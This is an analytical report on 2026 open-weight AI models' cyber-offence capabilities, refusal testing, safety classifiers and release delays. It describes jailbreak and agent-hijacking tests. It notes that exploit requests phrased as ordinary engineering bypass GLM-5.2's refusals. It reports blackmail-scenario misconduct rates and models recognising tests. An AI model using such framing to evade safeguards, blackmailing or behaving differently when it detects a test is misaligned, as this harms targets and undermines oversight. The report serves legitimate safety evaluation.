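Outside testers have found that the strongest Chinese open-weight models of 2026 will work on cyberattacks when a request reads like an ordinary technical task. At least one, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, refuses most openly malicious requests. Closed models block more, but part of their protection comes from filters that nobody can attach to a downloaded model. Testers have examined Western open-weight models much less, so their results are better evidence about Chinese developers' models than about open-weight models in general.

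### Kimi K3, four days before its weights

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July 2026. Moonshot released the weights on 27 July.

The assessment uses two tests. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, uses 41 vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each one, the model must build the most powerful exploit it can, and earns credit for intermediate steps such as crashing the program. The top level is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take over the target. The other test, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

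| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US closed models, filters off |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Arbitrary code execution, out of 41 tasks | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in "The Last Ones", out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts, which matters more to a defender than the averages do. UK AISI and CAISI therefore concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once someone had given it access. The best closed models complete the attack six or seven times out of ten. A real company would probably be harder to attack, because the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

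Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. But the institutes observed this in capability tests, and their assessment doesn't give a refusal rate or compare Kimi K3's safeguards with those of closed models. The institutes also ran only some of their cyber tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and they based their estimate of its overall cyber ability on ExploitBench alone.

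The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers one explanation for the low exploit scores. The US science adviser Michael Kratsios has accused Moonshot of distillation, saying it trained Kimi K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable model. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced offensive requests, so those outputs would contain few examples of exploit work. If the accusation is true, a closed developer's classifiers limited an open-weight model's abilities without Moonshot having to adopt any safety practice itself. But the scores don't prove the accusation, since a model that was some months behind would also do badly on the hardest tasks.

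After Kimi K3's release, the security company Irregular ran the downloaded weights on its own servers. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Kimi K3 is the first open-weight model Irregular has seen solve a challenge in CyScenarioBench, a set of multi-stage attack scenarios. At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model had scored zero on CyScenarioBench, and closed models first solved challenges in it a few months later. Kimi K3 solved none of the challenges in a harder set that requires new vulnerability research on real targets.

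### What GLM-5.2 refuses

SaferAI, the nonprofit whose director disputed that open weights help defenders, tested GLM-5.2 on offensive cyber tasks and on biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses. The Next Web reports that the model refused none of them. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark on it.

SaferAI also placed GLM-5.2 only a few months behind Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on cyber and biology tasks. The refusals make the cyber comparison harder to interpret, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have done the task. Scoring refusals as failures would make the model with stronger safeguards look less capable.

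CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (8 July 2026) reports a result that seems to contradict SaferAI's. CAISI wrote 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, each with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose, and GLM-5.2 refused most of them. It still refused most when CAISI tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks and kept whichever worked best on each model. But on ten ExploitBench tasks, which call for a working exploit without stating a criminal purpose, it never refused in up to 300 turns per task.

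The wording of the request probably explains most of the difference between the two testers' results. GLM-5.2 seems to have learned to recognise bad intentions when the user states them, and otherwise to treat exploit development as ordinary engineering. There is some reason for this, since professional security testers make the same requests, but it does little to stop a competent attacker, who has no reason to reveal a criminal purpose.

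GLM-5.2 answered CAISI's sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models in the test, but much more often and in more detail than the US models. CAISI scored whether the models answered and how much detail they gave, but did not check accuracy, so some of GLM-5.2's detailed answers may have been wrong.

GLM-5.2 did better at protecting its own users. CAISI tested it for agent hijacking, a form of prompt injection, through emails, calendar entries and documents. None of 31 publicly available attacks succeeded. When CAISI used an automated system to search for new attacks, the model withstood more rounds than the other open-weight models but fewer than the US closed ones.

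Z.ai had published no safety framework for this model and no results of its own on cyber capability, hijacking or safeguards. The tests suggest that, for ordinary refusals and hijacking, it had done more safety training than a reader of its documents would have expected.

Since then, Z.ai has delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks to strengthen its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), and an October headline in Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* refers to Kimi curbing cyber offence.

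### The trap in comparing open and closed models

Closed models are trained to refuse some requests and also have filters around them, which testers call system-level safeguards. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own servers gets only the trained refusals.

CAISI ran its capability tests on versions of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with the filters switched off. It ran its refusal tests on Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with the filters on, as the public gets them. Each choice is sensible on its own, because a capability test should measure the most a model can do and a refusal test should reflect what users meet. But anyone who combines the two sets of results will describe a closed model that nobody can use, because the capabilities were measured without the filters and the refusals with them.

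ExploitBench shows how much this matters. In CAISI's July report, Opus 4.8 scored 38.1 and GLM-5.2 scored 21.4, so the closed model looks nearly twice as dangerous. A member of the public can't use that version of Opus 4.8. If *b* is the share of its exploit work that the filters block, then what remains for an ordinary user is roughly

38.1 × (1 − *b*)

GLM-5.2 refused nothing on these tasks, so its users get the full 21.4. Anthropic's model, at 38.1, gives an ordinary attacker the same help if its filters stop a share *b* = 1 − 21.4/38.1, or about 44%. If they stop more than that, the weaker open-weight model gives more help. The same calculation for the leading US models in the Kimi K3 assessment, with 76.2% against 32.2%, gives about 58%. These figures are rough because ExploitBench awards partial credit, and an exploit blocked halfway may be useless to an attacker. Even so, a filter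 doesn't have to be close to perfect to make the stronger model less helpful to an ordinary attacker than the weaker one.

The refusal results are open to the opposite mistake. When GLM-5.2 answers more biology questions than Opus 4.8, it is tempting to conclude that Z.ai trained its model less carefully. Some of the difference may come from Anthropic's filters. Which safeguards should be on depends on what the tester wants to know:

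| Question | Open-weight model | Closed model |
|---|---|---|
| How much could the model do at most? | Refusals removed | Refusals and filters removed |
| What can an ordinary attacker get from it? | Refusals removed | All safeguards on |
| How well did the developer train its refusals? | As downloaded | Filters off, trained refusals left in |

CAISI left GLM-5.2's trained refusals in place in all its tests, so none of them exactly matches the first or second row. CAISI describes its results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model. The third row is the fairest test of whether open-weight developers have adopted safety training as closed developers practise it. CAISI evidently had access to closed models without filters, so it could have run that test, but it reported the closed models' refusals only with the filters on.

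Capability scores are also comparable only if the test set-up stays the same. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 on ExploitBench in CAISI's 8 July report and 24 in the joint assessment two weeks later. The difference is larger than the first report's standard error of 0.9, so something about the test had presumably changed. Kimi K3's score of 32 is best compared with the 24, which would give it a lead of 8 points over GLM-5.2 instead of about 11.

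Outside testers have also used capability tests to estimate how far open-weight models trail closed ones. In UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro each made five attempts at 70 short cyber tasks, from novice to expert level. GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months earlier. On "The Last Ones", GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older, while DeepSeek V4-Pro did not get as far as the weaker Sonnet 4.5. UK AISI puts the overall gap at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models from most of 2025. CAISI used different tasks and also found GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found the same, but judged GLM-5.2 less reliable than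 the closed models in that range.

That agreement makes the figure fairly reliable for cyber skills up to early 2026. UK AISI warns that the figure doesn't predict how soon open-weight models will match the larger jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. UK AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller.

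Safeguards hardly interfered with UK AISI's tests, which it completed even though DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few tasks, mostly in reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code). The open-weight models also cost less to run. One full run at the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at the developers' advertised prices. For the price of one Opus run, an attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which partly makes up for its lower skill.

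Closed models are vulnerable too. The nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of request, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* records vulnerabilities in every system the institute has tested, although the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart differed by a factor of 40.

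### One model with two sets of results

The same problem can arise within a single model. Agarwal's audit of Kimi K3 found that refusal rates differed greatly between Moonshot's hosted service and the official weights run elsewhere.

| Behaviour | Hosted by Moonshot, filter on | Official weights, no filter |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe prompts refused | 98% | 86.5% |
| Harmless prompts refused | 70% | 4% |
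| Misconduct in a staged blackmail scenario | 4% | 22–26% |

On these figures, the Kimi K3 weights are fairly well calibrated in what they refuse. The hosted service blocks somewhat more of the unsafe prompts but also rejects most of the harmless ones. A tester who used only the hosted service would have judged the model extremely cautious, although many of the refusals came from Moonshot's filter. In a multiple-choice test of biology knowledge, that filter returned empty answers to 93% of the questions. The weights got 88.9% of the questions right, but someone who marked the blanks as wrong would have concluded that the model had almost no knowledge of biology.

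Agarwal worked alone and ran the two versions with different reasoning settings, so the audit deserves much less trust than the government tests. The blackmail result is weaker still because Kimi K3's output identified the scenario as a test in all 100 transcripts that Agarwal read. Models may behave better in scenarios they identify as tests than in real use.

Among the comparison models, DeepSeek V4 Pro misbehaved in 98% of the blackmail runs, compared with 13% for GPT-4o and none for Claude Sonnet 4.6, both closed models. The two Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3, therefore differed more from each other than Kimi K3 did from either closed model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the least resistant of the four to jailbreaks. Single results from a small audit are weak evidence, but these suggest that being open-weight is a poor predictor of how a model behaves as released.

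Closed developers' safeguards can also hinder outside testers. OpenAI revoked Agarwal's access key, citing prohibited biological use, after its service received standard biology test questions from the audit.

### What Chinese testers have found

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), the state think tank that announced the Chinese safety commitments of 2024, runs a safety benchmark and works with the AIIA to get companies to take part. In July 2025 it released results for 15 models: nine of Alibaba's Qwen models, four of Zhipu's GLM models and two from DeepSeek. *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026), from the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's newsletter ChinAI, reports that CAICT rated one model a controllable risk, three low risk, nine medium risk and two high risk.

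CAICT, which has close ties to the industry it was rating, therefore gave 11 of the 15 models a medium or high rating. Its tests covered the safety of coding models, not weapons or autonomous attacks. It anonymised most of the results it reported, so customers can't use those ratings to avoid bad models, and the ratings put little pressure on the companies that made the models.

Some of CAICT's other results are similarly hard to use. It reported that harmful output from one unnamed Chinese reasoning model rose by 200% under attack, which could mean a rise from 1% of prompts to 3%, or from 20% to 60%. With the financial technology company Ant Group, CAICT found that 6% of DeepSeek R1's reasoning touched on sensitive categories, which it called a new kind of "content security risk". For 2026, CAICT invited companies to register their models for tests in June and July, after which it would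 issue certificates and publicise the results. Companies that expect to do badly can presumably decline to register.

Concordia AI's risk monitor is closer in subject matter to the British and American tests. *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* summarises the monitor's first report, for the third quarter of 2025, which covered models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. Concordia ran published benchmarks on cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control, then combined capability and safety results into a risk index for each area. A model can therefore score badly because it is very capable, because it refuses too little, or both.

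How often models refused harmful biology questions depended heavily on the benchmark. On one benchmark, 40% of models refused more than 80% of the harmful prompts. On another, only 15% of models refused that many, and 35% refused less than 20%. A developer could therefore report its results truthfully and still give a very different impression of its model's safety depending on which benchmark it chose.

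Concordia found that open-weight and closed models were generally similar in capability and safety, except that open-weight models scored lower in biology. It found large differences between companies. The GPT and Claude families kept stable, low risk scores, and only they consistently stayed above 80 out of 100 on a test of resistance to jailbreaks. DeepSeek and Qwen had early spikes in cyber, biological and chemical risk and then improved. Biological risk rose steeply for Tencent's Hunyuan, and loss-of-control risk rose sharply for xAI's Grok, even though Grok's leading models are closed.

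On 29 May 2026, Concordia reported in its newsletter that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. The cyber results for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 two months later are consistent with better misuse safeguards if developers have mainly improved refusals of openly harmful requests. Most refusal benchmarks consist of such requests, and GLM-5.2 also did well on them. Loss of control involves behaviour such as deceiving users, which refusal training would not obviously fix. In 2025, Concordia had used an honesty test as an early warning of loss of control, and 30% of models scored below 50 out of 100.

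In August, AI Safety in China reported that risk indices had risen severalfold as several models crossed a key threshold. Concordia had launched a second version of its platform on 19 July, so a change in method may account for part of that rise. DeepSeek commissioned one of Concordia's assessments, and Z.ai wrote a framework with it. Concordia therefore has more commercial reason than a government institute to stay on good terms with both companies, although its monitor's results are not favorable to either.

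### How little testers have compared Western open-weight models

CAISI reports that GLM-5.2 answers more biology questions than "US models", but every US model in that comparison is closed. The difference could be due to the developers' nationality, to open weights or to the filters, and the test can't separate them. Separating them would require running a Western open-weight model through the same refusal tests.

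CAISI did include OpenAI's gpt-oss in an earlier evaluation, of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, but the safety-relevant results covered only capability, not whether the models refused dangerous requests. The two models performed roughly equally on cyber tasks. Kimi K2 Thinking scored higher on CVE-Bench (50.5 to 42.2), and gpt-oss scored higher on Cybench (49.5 to 40.0). CAISI also measured censorship, using a set of Chinese Communist Party talking points, and found that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of them in Chinese and 7% in English.

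Ubicloud's *AI Safety Study for DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, and Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) tested NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra and two Chinese models on the same safety benchmarks, with Claude Opus 4.8 as the baseline. Superagent.sh carried out the study, which Ubicloud commissioned and published. Opus 4.8 did better than all three models, and its advantage was clearest when an automated attacker adapted to each model's answers. NVIDIA has a published safety framework, but its model still fell behind the closed baseline, as the other two did. This fits the pattern in the larger tests, where a developer's documents have been a poor guide to what its model refuses.

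## Have safety classifiers such as Llama Guard been taken up?

Meta, Google, IBM, NVIDIA, Alibaba, OpenAI and Mistral have all published safety classifiers, also called guards, that anyone can download and run alongside a model. Mistral released its guard in August 2026, although it had no full public framework in the middle of that year. Some developers clearly screen traffic on their own hosted services, but there is very little evidence about whether people who run downloaded models use guards.

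### How a classifier decides what to block

Llama Guard, which Meta released in December 2023, is a language model that judges conversations instead of taking part in them. As Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, explain, its input has four parts:

- a numbered list of harm categories, with a description of what is safe and unsafe in each
- an instruction to judge either the user's message or the assistant's reply
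- the conversation
- the form the answer must take

The model then writes "safe" or "unsafe", and after "unsafe" it lists the numbers of the categories violated. In one of Meta's examples, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the assistant suggests stealing one from a zoo. The question is safe, but the reply falls under criminal planning.

Before it writes a word, a language model computes a score for every word it could write next. An operator can turn these scores into a probability that the content is harmful. Mistral's guard, Shieldstral, answers a yes/no question about the content, and Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Shieldstral*, compute its safety score *s* from the model's raw scores for the two answers:

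*s* = exp(*z*_yes) / (exp(*z*_yes) + exp(*z*_no))

If the raw scores are 2 for "yes" and 1 for "no", then *s* is about 0.73. The operator chooses a threshold and blocks anything above it. Mistral's evaluations use 0.5, which would block this item, while a more permissive service could choose 0.8 and let it through.

Three measures describe how well this works:

- Recall is the share of harmful items that the guard flags.
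- The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags.
- Precision is the share of flagged items that really are harmful.

Suppose a service receives one million prompts, of which 1,000 are harmful, and its guard has 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate. The guard catches 900 of the harmful prompts but also flags 1% of the 999,000 harmless ones, which is 9,990. Its precision is therefore 900 / (900 + 9,990), or about 8%. More than nine out of ten blocked prompts are harmless, even though the guard classifies most prompts of each kind correctly.

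Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but also lets more harm through. Say a higher threshold catches only 700 harmful prompts and flags 999 harmless ones. Precision rises to 41%, and the guard misses another 200 harmful prompts. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, offers a simple way to compare such settings:

cost = (1 − *π*) × false positive rate + *π* × *λ* × miss rate

Here *π* is the share of prompts that are harmful, and *λ* is how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. In the example, the lower threshold is better only if a miss is at least 45 times as bad as a false alarm. A miss is plausibly that much worse when the prompt asks for help with a biological weapon, but probably not when it asks for a rude joke, so it makes little sense to use one threshold for all categories.

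This problem doesn't show up in most published tests because they contain roughly as many harmful items as harmless ones. Their usual metric is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The first guard in the example would have an F1 of 94% on a test with 1,000 items of each kind, but only 15% on the million prompts.

### From Llama Guard to Shieldstral

Closed tools for moderating content existed before Llama Guard. Inan and colleagues name the Perspective API and services from OpenAI and Microsoft, and report that none treated the user's message and the assistant's reply as separate problems, that each enforced a fixed policy, and that customers could not retrain them. Meta's Llama Guard treated messages and replies separately, let operators edit the category list, and had weights they could download and retrain.

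So open-weight developers helped create this practice rather than simply adopting it from closed ones. Meta did draw on a closed developer's work, taking the prompts for its 13,997 examples from a public Anthropic dataset. Its own specialists labeled the examples, and it trained the guard on about three quarters of them. But the design came from Meta, whose leading models were open, and OpenAI later published a guard, gpt-oss-safeguard, that leaves even more to the operator. *AprielGuard*, a December 2025 paper on a rival guard, notes that OpenAI's guard has no default policy, so the operator has to write one. An open-weight developer therefore had a version of the idea first, though this doesn't prove that OpenAI got it from Meta.

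The borrowing is more direct in Llama Guard's categories. Meta began with six: violence and hate, sexual content, guns and illegal weapons, controlled substances, self-harm, and criminal planning. It later switched to a hazard list from MLCommons, an industry group that develops benchmarks, and Llama Guard 3 added "Code Interpreter Abuse" to that list. Llama Guard 4, which also handles images, keeps the extended list. In November 2026, Llama Guard 4 was still the Meta classifier that rival developers used for comparison.

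Mistral then merged 11 earlier lists into 73 categories for Shieldstral's training. Some of the categories have the same names as Meta's. "Guns and Illegal Weapons" appears in Meta's 2023 list, and "Indiscriminate Weapons" and "Code Interpreter Abuse" appear in the Llama Guard 4 list that Hugging Face reproduces. Mistral probably got these names from Meta indirectly, since its 11 lists came from public datasets.

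Operators using Shieldstral ask it a question, such as whether the content promotes physical violence, and never have to see those categories. They change the policy by changing the question. Mistral argues in *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) that no single list of categories can be correct, because the same text may be fine in a tool for security researchers and harmful on a mental-health platform.

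Google and Alibaba kept fixed lists of harm categories. Google's ShieldGemma covers sexually explicit content, dangerous content, hate and harassment, which are four of the five categories in the Gemma 4 report. The Qwen team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) lists nine categories for Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, including copyright violation, jailbreaks and "Politically Sensitive Topics". The written definition of "Politically Sensitive Topics" covers only deliberate and demonstrable falsehoods about governments, history or public figures, and partly overlaps with Meta's categories for elections and defamation. The definition does not establish how the guard treats true but unwelcome statements. Graham Webster of Stanford, cited by The Next Web, says that China's rules target political content and social stability more than catastrophic misuse.

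Qwen3Guard also adds a middle label, "controversial", between safe and unsafe. The Qwen team trained a strict and a loose guard model on different mixes of data and marked items as controversial where the two models' labels differed. An operator can count controversial items as safe or unsafe. A second version of Qwen3Guard checks a reply word by word as the main model writes it, so a service can stop the reply partway through.

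NVIDIA built its Nemotron guard on Meta's Llama 3.1 and lets users define their own categories. IBM's Granite Guardian comes in several sizes, and version 3.3 can give a verdict immediately or after reasoning.

These lists do not correspond well to the severe risks in safety frameworks. Meta's first list put biological and chemical weapons in the same category as guns. Qwen3Guard puts all weapons under violence and groups hacking with theft under non-violent illegal acts. A classifier using such a list should catch an open request for a nerve agent, but it would probably let through many of the exploit-writing tasks that GLM-5.2 accepted, because those looked like ordinary engineering.

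### How well the guards do in tests

*TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the most useful independent comparison, tested 18 guards on 1,993 prompts in English and Chinese and on models' replies to them. The table shows its results alongside those from Mistral's own evaluation. All scores are F1 percentages, and the last column covers languages outside a group of ten major ones.

| Guard | Harm categories | Independent test, prompts | Independent test, replies | Mistral's test, English prompts | Mistral's test, prompts in other languages |
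|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 14 | 66.5 | 62.9 | 56.9 | 48.0 |
| ShieldGemma (9B) | 4 | 60.5 | 57.9 | 52.0 | 33.0 |
| Nemotron guard (8B) | Standard list or the user's own | 86.0 | 80.8 | 89.6 | 79.1 |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 9 | 88.4 | 83.6 | 85.6 | 68.0 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20B) | The user's own policy | 87.0 | 81.4 | 87.7 | 82.3 |
| Shieldstral (3B) | The user's own question | Not included | Not included | 91.4 | 68.7 |

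The guards from Meta and Google do badly in both tests. In the independent test, 57% of the prompts were harmful, so flagging every prompt would give an F1 score of about 73%. Llama Guard 4 and ShieldGemma scored below that. Llama Guard 4 is also worse at text than Llama Guard 3, which scored 73.1% on the same prompts. The Qwen team's tests on English prompts show a similar drop, from 79.4% to 75.9%.

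Qwen3Guard's narrow lead over gpt-oss-safeguard means less. Wu and colleagues labelled the data by a majority vote of three Chinese models, one of them from Alibaba, which also makes Qwen3Guard. The guard may share that model's judgement. The Qwen team's own claim to the best results depends on counting the better of the strict and loose settings for each of seven sets of English prompts, which gives an average of 90.0. An operator has to choose one setting in advance, and with either one the average is about 86, slightly below the 87.0 of PolyGuard, a rival built on an earlier Qwen model.

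Independent testers disagree about the kind of mistake ShieldGemma makes. Hu found that it missed 50.2% of harmful items, partly because its four categories leave out so much, while Wu and colleagues found that it mostly erred by flagging harmless content. ShieldGemma needs a written policy, which the two teams may have worded differently. When Mistral tested it with specific questions, such as one about kidnapping, it often scored above 90, so its short list of categories may be more of a problem than the underlying model. Both teams found that Llama Guard 3 misses a lot of harmful content, 34.5% of harmful items in Hu's test.

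That separate Mistral test also covers weapons of mass destruction. Gpt-oss-safeguard scored 96.6 and Shieldstral 93.6, compared with 67.8 for Llama Guard 4 and 64.9 for Qwen3Guard. Each text about such weapons came with a matching one about conventional weapons, which the guard was not supposed to flag. A guard that flagged both would score 67, so the two weaker guards probably flagged most of the texts about weapons of mass destruction but couldn't distinguish them from the matching ones.

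The number of languages a developer lists is not a good guide to a classifier's performance either. The Qwen team claims that Qwen3Guard supports 119 languages, while the cloud company Baseten's *Mistral Shieldstral 1.0 3B* page lists 12 for Shieldstral. Yet Qwen3Guard did no better than Shieldstral in languages outside the ten major ones. Shieldstral tied for the highest score on English prompts but scored only 55.5 on Indonesian ones. Llama Guard 3 officially covers eight languages, which do not include Chinese.

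False alarms probably matter more to anyone running a service than any of these averages. *Exstill* (2026), which presents a competing guard, reports that gpt-oss-safeguard and two sizes of Qwen3Guard flagged between 17.8% and 29.2% of a set of harmless items. At 17.8%, the service with a million prompts would block about 178,000 harmless ones. *Semalith v1.4* (2026), which also presents a competing guard, reports that Granite Guardian 3.3 flagged 55% of 532 harmless items and calls this a serious concern, although its own guard flagged 47% of them. Rates in ordinary traffic should be much lower, because test sets often include harmless text that resembles harmful text, but even the 1% rate in the worked example was enough to make most flags wrong.

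### Who runs them

The best evidence that developers use safety classifiers comes from their own services. When Mistral (2024) released a moderation API with nine categories, it said it already used the API to moderate its chatbot, Le Chat. Ponak writes in *Welcoming Mistral's Shieldstral to the ROOST Model Community* that Mistral first built Shieldstral as an internal tool, to screen fine-tuning data and to check the inputs and outputs of the language models in its product Vibe.

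Chinese developers filter their hosted services too. DeepSeek has a separate risk control system, and Moonshot runs a filter on its Kimi K3 service. It is unclear whether either uses one of the published guards. Moonshot's filter seems to block many harmless prompts, since the hosted service refused far more of them in Agarwal's audit than the weights alone did.

Cloud platforms make guards easy to get. NVIDIA offers Llama Guard 4 on its platform although it has its own guards, Microsoft's catalogue includes Llama Guard 3, and Baseten offers Shieldstral. Meta has built Llama Guard 4 into a moderation service, according to the model card, *Llama Guard 4 12B*. These listings show that the companies expect some demand. But adding a model to a catalogue takes little effort, and the listings don't show how many customers switch the guard on.

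The evidence is thinnest for people who download the weights. Download counts don't help much, because one automated system can fetch the same files many times and researchers download guards just to compare them. Ponak's article offers slightly better evidence, reporting that "a handful of organizations" using tools and models from ROOST, a group that promotes open-source safety tools, run two types of guard at different stages. One type gives an instant verdict, and the other reasons first and can explain its decision. ROOST has an interest in presenting this work as successful.

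Mozilla.ai's documentation page *Llama Guard* describes a tool for people who host their own models. The tool runs Llama Guard 3 but leaves out Llama Guard 4 because the newer model's image processing doesn't fit the tool's design. People who rely on the tool have to stay with the older version, though given the test results, they may not lose much.

Cost also limits use. Ponak notes that it often decides whether an operator checks every request or only a sample. Mistral says that Shieldstral runs on a single graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory. It needs to produce only one word per verdict, while gpt-oss-safeguard writes out its reasoning each time. But a service enforcing ten separate policies with Shieldstral has to ask it ten questions about each item, which reduces the saving.

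Developers can also use guards in training. The Qwen team used Qwen3Guard to score a model's answers during safety training, and reports that the model became much safer while staying about as helpful. Mistral screens its fine-tuning data, which also affects the model's behavior. Only these uses of a guard affect the model that users download, although users can still remove its refusals with further training.

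### Why a guard cannot bind someone who runs the model alone

A guard is a separate program with its own weights. The main model works without it, and nothing in the model's files can check whether a guard is running. A developer could bundle Shieldstral with the model and include code that sends every prompt through it first, but a user could delete that code or load the model with other software. Users of a closed service can't easily avoid the guard, because their prompts pass through the company's servers.

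Anyone planning an attack with a downloaded model will therefore leave the guard out. Publishing the guard's weights could also help attackers get past it on services that use it, since they can test wordings in private until one works. A closed developer can notice hundreds of failed attempts from one account.

A guard still helps operators who want to keep their service safe. A bank doesn't want its customer chatbot to give out personal data, and it has no reason to remove a filter it installed. The same is true of a school, or a nonprofit that moderates a forum. Before Llama Guard, an organisation like this could pay for a closed moderation service or go without. Now it can run a guard on its own hardware, keep its users' messages private and write its own policy. The policy needs some care, because in ROOST's tests Shieldstral did better with detailed instructions than with short ones.

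Companies that host open-weight models could do the most to get safety classifiers used. A model as large as Kimi K3 is too big for most people's own machines, so they have to rent access. If the host ran a guard on every request, customers couldn't switch it off, and the open-weight model would have much the same protection as a closed one for everyone without a large cluster. Hosts have little reason to do this unless customers or regulators ask for it, since false alarms drive users to competitors that offer the same weights without a filter. The company that hosted the Kimi K3 weights for Agarwal's audit had no such filter.

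## Have open-weight developers delayed or limited releases on safety grounds?

Several open-weight developers have delayed a release or changed how they trained a model, citing safety. OpenAI postponed gpt-oss in July 2025. In August 2026 Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks, and that autumn Moonshot and Tencent excluded hacking material from the training of their new models. All four then published the weights. Alibaba and Meta have kept their strongest models closed, though both also have commercial reasons to do so.

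### Delays between launch and download

Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 as a hosted service on 14 August 2026. The model has the same base as GLM-5.2, and its gains come from later training. According to Axios, that training included practice at finding vulnerabilities in controlled environments. Z.ai writes in its model card, *GLM-5.3*, that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected". The ExploitBench score rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. On ExploitGym, a set of 869 exploitation tasks, GLM-5.3 solved 130 under the longer time limit, compared with 39 for GLM-5.2. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, Z.ai wanted a model that was better at finding flaws and got one that was also much better at exploiting them.

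Z.ai gave selected security partners early access and promised to complete its assessments and strengthen its safeguards before publishing the weights. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) mentions added safeguards to reject malicious requests. Baptista and Chen of Reuters quote an expert who knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly citing safety as its reason for delaying weights.

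It is much less clear what the two weeks changed. As of 6 September, the model card had no safety section and no results from the evaluation. Its cyber scores were the ones Z.ai gave at launch, so either the published weights are as good at hacking as the launch version or Z.ai did not repeat the tests. The first explanation seems more likely, because Z.ai had promised better safeguards, not a less skilled model.

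Z.ai also released the weights of a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, while still holding back the full model. By 2 September people had downloaded Flash about 441,000 times and the full model about 94,000 times, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. Flash has no known cyber scores. If it is nearly as good at hacking, holding back the full model gave very little protection.

Two weeks is also close to the usual gap between a hosted launch and the weights, as four other Chinese releases from 2026 show.

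| Model | Hosted launch | Weights | Gap | Safety given as the reason for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 16 July | 27 July | 11 days | Not found |
| GLM-5.3 | 14 August | 28 August | 14 days | Yes |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 23 October | 4 November | 12 days | Not found |
| Hy4 | 4 November | 20 November | 16 days | Not found |
| Hy4 Flash | 16 November | 18 November | 2 days | Not found |

Even the length of the 14-day hold is uncertain. 凤凰网's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) reports that Z.ai announced the weights on the evening of 28 August, while noze found that they had appeared on the 25th, ahead of schedule. The files may have gone up before the announcement. Z.ai described the two weeks of evaluation as an addition to its normal process, and Flash had no such hold, so Z.ai may well have released GLM-5.3 sooner without the cyber concern. But the wait would not have seemed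 unusual to users compared with those for Kimi K3 or Hy4.

OpenAI's delay of gpt-oss was longer. On 11 July 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company was postponing the launch planned for the following week because it needed to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas. He gave no new date. OpenAI released the weights on 5 August, 25 days later. It used some of that time for safety work, though it may also have wanted to catch up with a competitor. Moonshot released Kimi K2 on the day of Altman's post, and OpenAI included that model in its biology comparison, so it almost certainly tested Kimi K2 during the delay.

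OpenAI also tried a much slower staged release in 2019, with GPT-2. Citing the risk of misuse, it published the smallest version in February and the largest in November, and watched for harm in between. It could do this because it had few competitors at the time. In 2026, the lead among open-weight models lasts weeks. Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August, and by late October Moonshot had a model that beat it on most published tests.

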